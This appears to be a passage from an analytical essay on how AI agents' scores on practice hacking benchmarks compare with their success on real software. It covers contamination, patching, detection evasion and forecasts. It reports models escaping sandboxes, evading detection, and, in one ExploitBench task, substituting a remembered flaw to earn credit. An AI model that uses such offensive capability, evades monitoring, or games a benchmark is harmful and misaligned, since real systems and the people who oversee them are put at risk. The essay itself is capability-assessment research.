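The index mixes practice code with real code. Of the fifteen entries in Epoch AI's list, four are collections of CTFs, three are simulated multi-stage attacks, and five use real vulnerabilities. The other three are a security company's private test of web exploits, a test of turning plain instructions into commands, and a test of writing rules to detect attacks.

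An index of this kind can rise by the same amount whether the gap narrows or widens. This is true, for example, of a simplified index that averages a model's log-odds on one practice test and one real test.

| Model | Practice | Real | Index | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 82% | 18% | 0 | 3 |
| New model, better only on real code | 82% | 50% | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| New model, better only on practice code | 95% | 18% | 0.75 | 4.5 |

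Both new models have an index of 0.75, although the gap has halved for one and grown by half for the other. The Cyber-ECI's method is more elaborate but has the same limitation. It gives each benchmark a fixed difficulty, so if real code became easier relative to practice code, the formula would fit the scores poorly. One could detect this by fitting separate indexes for practice code and real code, or by checking whether newer models do better on real code than the formula predicts.

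Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from big improvements on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and AISI's simulated networks, three of which use real code. These improvements may not show that the gap is narrowing, because the model scored close to the maximum on Cybench and CyberGym, where its scores could not have risen as much.

Time horizons have the same problem when researchers pool different kinds of task. In Peters's first estimate, three of the five benchmarks were CTFs, and those three supplied all the longer tasks. The five-month doubling time therefore reflects progress on practice code at least as much as on real code. Lyptus's work also included a CTF collection, InterCode-CTF.

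The Cyber-ECI also mostly measures exploit writing. When Epoch AI published it in June 2026, models had already saturated every benchmark that measured how well they find vulnerabilities in source code. A trend in the index is therefore weak evidence about attacks on software with no known flaw.

### How past forecasts fared

Researchers have published more trend lines than forecasts of hacking scores, and AISI warns that its own curve is not a prediction. Used as forecasts, the trend lines would have been too low. Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months from then, they would take 23 months to reach eight hours. It took only eight months for the newer version of Mythos Preview to complete all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, although six tasks are too few to measure its horizon exactly.

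Peters's trend would also have underestimated later progress. His first estimate, from earlier in 2025, put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes. At five months per doubling, models would have needed 25 months to reach the 3.2 hours that Lyptus measured for Opus 4.6, but that model came out in February 2026. Part of this difference is due to method, since Peters gave models a single try and relied heavily on AI to estimate how long tasks take humans. But Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex were also above both of Lyptus's own trend lines, according to Jack Clark's *Import AI 452*.

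Predictions made in words were no more accurate. Xiao and colleagues expected the growth in smart-contract thefts to level off eventually, but half a year later Cheng and colleagues found that the growth had sped up. Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months of May 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. It scored 27% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 29% for Mythos Preview, though ordinary customers get it with safeguards.

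In May 2026, AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. Five months after Mythos Preview, Astra scored twice as high on CyScenarioBench. This favors a faster trend, or at least counts against a long pause after the jump.

Tests outside security have also become obsolete quickly. As Carlini and colleagues note, models effectively solved GLUE and SuperGLUE, two tests of language understanding, within a year of their introduction. Researchers then wrote tests of more advanced knowledge, such as GPQA, but the best GPQA score rose from 39% in November 2023 to 87.7% by the end of 2024.

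Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how good models would become, which is a reason to give more weight to high forecasts for real code, but not to assume that every trend will speed up. Forecasters who have often been too low may also overcorrect. Besides, their errors were about how good models would become, not about the gap between practice code and real code, and someone who underestimated both scores equally would have got the gap right. But on tests where the practice score is already 100%, anyone who underestimates the score on real code will overestimate the gap by the same number of points.

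## The case for expecting the gap to persist

The gap could persist even if agents become much better at attacking real code. Evaluators write harder tests to replace the ones agents solve, and defenders repair the flaws agents find. Some of the highest scores on known flaws may come partly from memory. A real attacker also has to stay unnoticed, and the newest models are hardly better at this than their predecessors.

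### Harder tests replace solved ones

If people call a test realistic only while agents still fail it, the gap will never close. In early 2025, CVE-Bench, which uses real web flaws, was a hard test. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired it and adopted tests on browser engines and operating systems. Irregular has also moved to harder targets. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular called FrontierCyber, the newest of its three sets of tests, "a meaningful step change" in how it evaluates models.

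GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's short vulnerability research and exploitation tasks. If those tasks represent practice code, the size of the model's gap varies greatly with the test chosen to represent real code.

| Test | Task | Astra's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 100% | 0 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox | 85% | 15 |
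| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws, nearly all of them zero-days, in software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 45% | 55 |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and Linux | 42% | 58 |
| FrontierCyber | Attack current products with nothing planted | 38% | 62 |

But a harder test is not necessarily more realistic. ExploitBench uses flaws from a real browser engine, so it is still realistic even though Astra has exploited them. Evaluators look for tests that the best models still fail, so current tests are probably harder than a random sample of the software people run, which would include many old and badly maintained systems.

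The gap has already closed or nearly closed on some fixed sets of real flaws, such as CVE-Bench and ExploitBench. The remaining argument for a lasting gap is that the most important systems are often the best protected, so agents may keep failing on the targets people care about most. But that would be a gap between easy and hard targets, not between practice code and real code.

### A web test that agents mostly fail

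A test can also be hard without containing real code. According to BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, the best model in late November 2026 solved only 22 of 100 targets, which are websites and the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. The agents get no source code or hints. BB Arena built the targets from its own security research and keeps them private so that models can't train on them. The vulnerabilities resemble real ones, but the targets were made to be attacked, so they are closer to practice code than to real code.

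Strict grading explains part of the low score. Each target has four stages, and an agent has to prove that it completed all four. The leading model, Claude Opus 5, completed 178 of the 400 stages. Suppose it had the same independent chance *q* of passing each stage that it reached. Solving 22% of the targets then implies

*q*⁴ = 0.22, so *q* ≈ 0.68

At that rate the model would have completed about 170 stages, close to the actual number. If *q* rose to 0.9, it would solve about 66 targets instead of 22, so moderate progress at each stage could raise the score very quickly.

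BB Arena sells similar targets to AI developers as training material, so it has a commercial interest in a test on which models score poorly. Its ranking also omits GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. BB Arena left 11 of its 31 configurations unranked because the models refused to continue on more than 10 of the 100 targets, and some of the strongest models may be among them.

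The agents also had fairly small token budgets. Opus 5 used about 7 million tokens per target, while GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73 million to solve Zero Energy. The 22% is a reasonable estimate of what a willing, commercially available model does on a small budget, but a poor estimate of what the best agents can do.

### Remembered flaws and new flaws

Contamination may inflate scores on known flaws, because public records of old vulnerabilities often include working exploits.

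OpenAI found that Astra relied on memory in one ExploitBench task. The model received the description and patch for one V8 flaw but failed to exploit that flaw. It then recalled a different V8 flaw and used it to run unauthorized code. Unlike ExploitGym, ExploitBench gives full credit for this.

OpenAI reports much lower scores for both of its models on its set of 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026.

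| Model | ExploitBench | Newer flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

OpenAI considers Sol's 5.5% misleadingly low because the model repeatedly hit the 300-turn limit. The 11.5% is fairer to compare with Astra's 39%.

Astra's drop from 100% to 39% looks like a measure of contamination, but the two tests also differ in scoring. On the original flaws, OpenAI combines what a model achieves in five attempts and gives partial credit. On the newer flaws, it reports how often the model runs unauthorized code. Since 39% of 20 is not a whole number, this is presumably an average over several attempts at each flaw. If Astra had the same independent 39% chance on every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five tries on

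1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 92%

of them. If it instead always succeeded on some flaws and always failed on the rest, five tries would still give 39%. The true figure is somewhere in between, so the change in scoring could explain most of the drop or almost none of it.

The newer test may also be harder in other ways. It includes official releases of Chrome, while the original uses only the browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow an attacker to run code under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible.

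Contamination also can't explain the progress from Sol to Astra. On the newer flaws, which neither model could remember, Astra's odds of success were about five times Sol's, even using Sol's higher score. If Astra were better mainly because it remembered more, its lead should have shrunk on these flaws. Claude Mythos Preview's success on Windows flaws newer than its training data supports the same conclusion.

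Some agents did worse in live CTF competitions than on old puzzles, which suggests that practice scores can be contaminated too. A fair estimate of the gap therefore needs both new practice code and new real code. SRE-Bench comes fairly close to providing the practice code. It has 262 compiled programs made from 19 privately developed ones, and the agent has to work out how each program functions without its source code. Attackers need this skill, although using it isn't an attack in itself.

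| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, one try | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Newer V8 flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| Gap in points | 44 | 49 |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.3 | 2.4 |

By this comparison, the gap hardly changed while both scores rose a lot. This is some of the better evidence that the gap persists, because memory had little or no effect on the scores and none of them is at 0% or 100%. But the two tests require different skills, and with only 20 newer flaws, the estimated change in the gap could easily be off by more than 1 log-odds.

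### Defenders with the same models

Software companies can search their own code with the same models that attackers use. If they search first and fix what they find, attackers are left with the flaws the models miss. OpenAI has made this its strategy. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it wrote that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare" and that it wants to equip them before attackers use AI at scale.

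Flaws are already being repaired on a large scale. TestingCatalog reported in June 2026 that Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding and fixing flaws, had scanned more than 30,000 code bases since March. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and the tool had automatically detected at least 500,000 more fixes. These totals don't show how many of the findings an attacker could have exploited.

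If each search has an independent 50% chance of finding any given flaw, and defenders fix what they find, only about 6% of the flaws remain after four searches. An attacker using the same model will then find very little. In practice, some flaws are much harder for a model to find than others, so more would remain after repeated searches, but an attacker with the same model would also struggle to find them.

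This protection may last only until a better model comes out. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious new vulnerabilities in Firefox even though earlier AI models had already checked the browser. Bot Mutiny reports that Mozilla itself rated all 81 as high severity and began releasing fixes soon after OpenAI reported them. The disappointing search of curl suggests that the number of flaws left for a stronger model to find varies from program to program.

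Whoever gets a new model first therefore has an advantage, and so far developers have often given new models to defenders first. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model that only approved security organizations can use. If this continues, attackers will usually target software that a model at least as good as theirs has already searched for flaws.

Patching could also keep scores on current products low while agents improve. FrontierCyber uses off-the-shelf software, so if Irregular keeps updating its targets, each new agent will face products that earlier agents helped to repair. New agents might then score 38% year after year, even if they are far better than earlier ones.

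The main objection is that a patch helps only those who install it. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's Windows Autopatch as an example of relatively fast updating. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organization's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. At that pace, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any of the devices received the patch.

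Defenders used to have more time. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 disclosed vulnerabilities. Xiao and colleagues worry most about industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances, which often have fixed maintenance schedules or depend on a manufacturer for updates.

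Fixing more flaws could even make people who are slow to update less safe, since agents can now turn some patches into exploits within hours. The 81 Firefox fixes make the browser safer for people who install them, but attackers can also use them to find flaws in older copies.

Some kinds of real code will probably become easier to attack than others. Well-maintained products may stay hard for agents to attack, especially if developers rewrite important parts in programming languages that prevent memory errors, as Xiao and colleagues recommend, while neglected systems will get easier to attack with every new model. An average gap for all real code would hide this difference.

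### Staying unnoticed

Most tests don't penalize an agent for setting off alarms, but an attacker on a monitored network may get only one try. Irregular tests evasion, the ability to avoid detection, separately from other skills. In its short challenges, Astra scored 52% on evasion and Sol scored 51%, although Astra scored 100% in both other subjects.

Astra solved 20 of the 22 short challenges at least once. Since it always succeeded in the other two subjects, both unsolved challenges must be about evasion. If there are seven evasion challenges, Astra succeeded about 73% of the time on the five it could solve. It may therefore be fairly good at some kinds of evasion and unable to do others.

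Even a small risk of detection adds up over a long attack. If each step has an independent probability *d* of exposing the attacker, and exposure ends the attack, the chance of completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones without exposure is (1 − *d*)³².

| Risk of exposure per step | Chance of staying unnoticed for 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 2% | 52% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 3% |

If each step of an attack on real code carried a 5% risk of failure that technical skill could not reduce, even an agent with perfect technical skill would fail about four out of five 30-step attacks. Practice code rarely carries this risk, so getting better at writing exploits would not by itself close this part of the gap.

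It is much less certain how long this will limit agents. Irregular compared only two models from one company on a handful of evasion challenges, so its flat result doesn't establish a trend. Evasion may improve in jumps, as exploit writing did. Agents have also already got past some defenses that react automatically, such as the software that blocks suspicious activity on the machines in Zero Energy.

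Attackers can also avoid much of the risk by developing an exploit on a private copy of the software, which helps against common products but not against a network whose layout they can't see. Or a human can handle the evasion and leave the rest to an agent. Xiao and colleagues note that the main obstacle used to be the shortage of people who could write exploits.

Finally, many organizations don't monitor their networks closely, and an agent that makes a lot of noise can succeed against them.

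### Skill that doesn't carry over

Training a model on practice code may raise its practice scores without making it much better at attacking real code. In AutoAdvExBench, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched Claude Opus 4 on the exercises but broke less than half as many real defenses.

Newer results show that even success on one kind of real code does not reliably predict success on another. GPT-6 Cyber, the version of Astra tuned for security work, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with Astra's 42.4%. It also found 40.3% of the flaws in a new test on web applications without source code, while Astra found 32.0%. Yet Astra solved more of FrontierCyber, according to *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum. Specialized training evidently improved some skills but not performance on current products.

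Models from different companies vary even more.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 70% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 12.5% |
| BB Arena | 12% | 22% |

Sol and Opus 5 are close on ExploitBench, but Sol is far ahead on SRE-Bench and Opus 5 is well ahead on BB Arena. Some of this may be due to differences in scaffolds, effort settings or refusals rather than skill. Newer models also sometimes did worse than older ones on BB Arena. GPT-6 Sol solved 5 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12, although GPT-6 Sol used less than half as many tokens.

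This unreliability is a weaker reason to expect a lasting gap than it may seem. If practice scores predict real scores poorly, real scores can also rise faster than practice scores, as they did from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4. The argument works only if developers concentrate on practice code, and they have less and less reason to, because practice scores are near the maximum and they can now train models on real vulnerabilities. General improvements also seem to raise scores on very different tests at once. Astra outperformed Sol on every exploitation test that OpenAI reported, and on Sandbox Bench it succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for Sol.

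### A similar gap in programming

Programming has a similar problem. Code can pass every automatic test and still be too messy for other programmers to accept. On two programming benchmarks, Sol scored 72.7% on DeepSWE but only 47.5% on the main part of FrontierCode, for which OpenAI told the model to aim for "clean, mergeable code". Astra scored 74.1% and 53.3%. The difference between the scores therefore fell from 25 points to 21, but the benchmarks' tasks also differ in ways other than the standard of quality.

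If a gap between test results and useful work persists in programming, where developers have invested so much, that is some reason to expect it to persist in hacking too. But Astra also does well on some real programming work. OpenAI tested it on 41 bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, slightly higher than its score on DeepSWE.

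The comparison with hacking also has an important flaw. Useful code has to be readable, fit the rest of the project and keep working for years, while an exploit only has to work. A model that writes ugly but functional code could therefore be an effective attacker, even if developers would find it frustrating to work with. An attacker's remaining difficulties, such as choosing targets and avoiding detection, have little to do with code quality.

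### Limits that agents have already passed

Several apparent limits on what agents could do have disappeared, some of them within months.

| Apparent limit | Date | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attacks on image defenses "cannot be automated" | 2020 | Agents broke 37% of real defenses by July 2025 |
| No model solved a Cybench puzzle that took the fastest team over 11 minutes | 2024 | Mythos Preview solved every puzzle in April 2026 |
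| Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower | April 2026 | A newer version completed it a month later |
| Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox in ExploitBench | May 2026 | Astra scored 100% by September |
| GPT-5.6 couldn't build complete attacks on hardened targets | Summer 2026 | Astra built them for a browser and an operating system by September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy | 2026 | Astra solved it in every completed run |

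MindFort, a security vendor, made the statement about GPT-5.6 and hardened targets. Like most of the other statements, it fairly described the models of its time and became misleading only when people treated it as a lasting limit.

Astra passed the hardened-target limit without technical help from people. OpenAI had experts supervise the tests for safety and check the results, but did not allow them to give the model ideas or steer its research. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. It broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, though the experts discovered that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours in total.

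Astra still has limits, at least in Irregular's tests. It broke no fully hardened target and failed all seven of FrontierCyber's Elite challenges. But with so few challenges, a true success rate of 10 or 20% on them would also fit the result.
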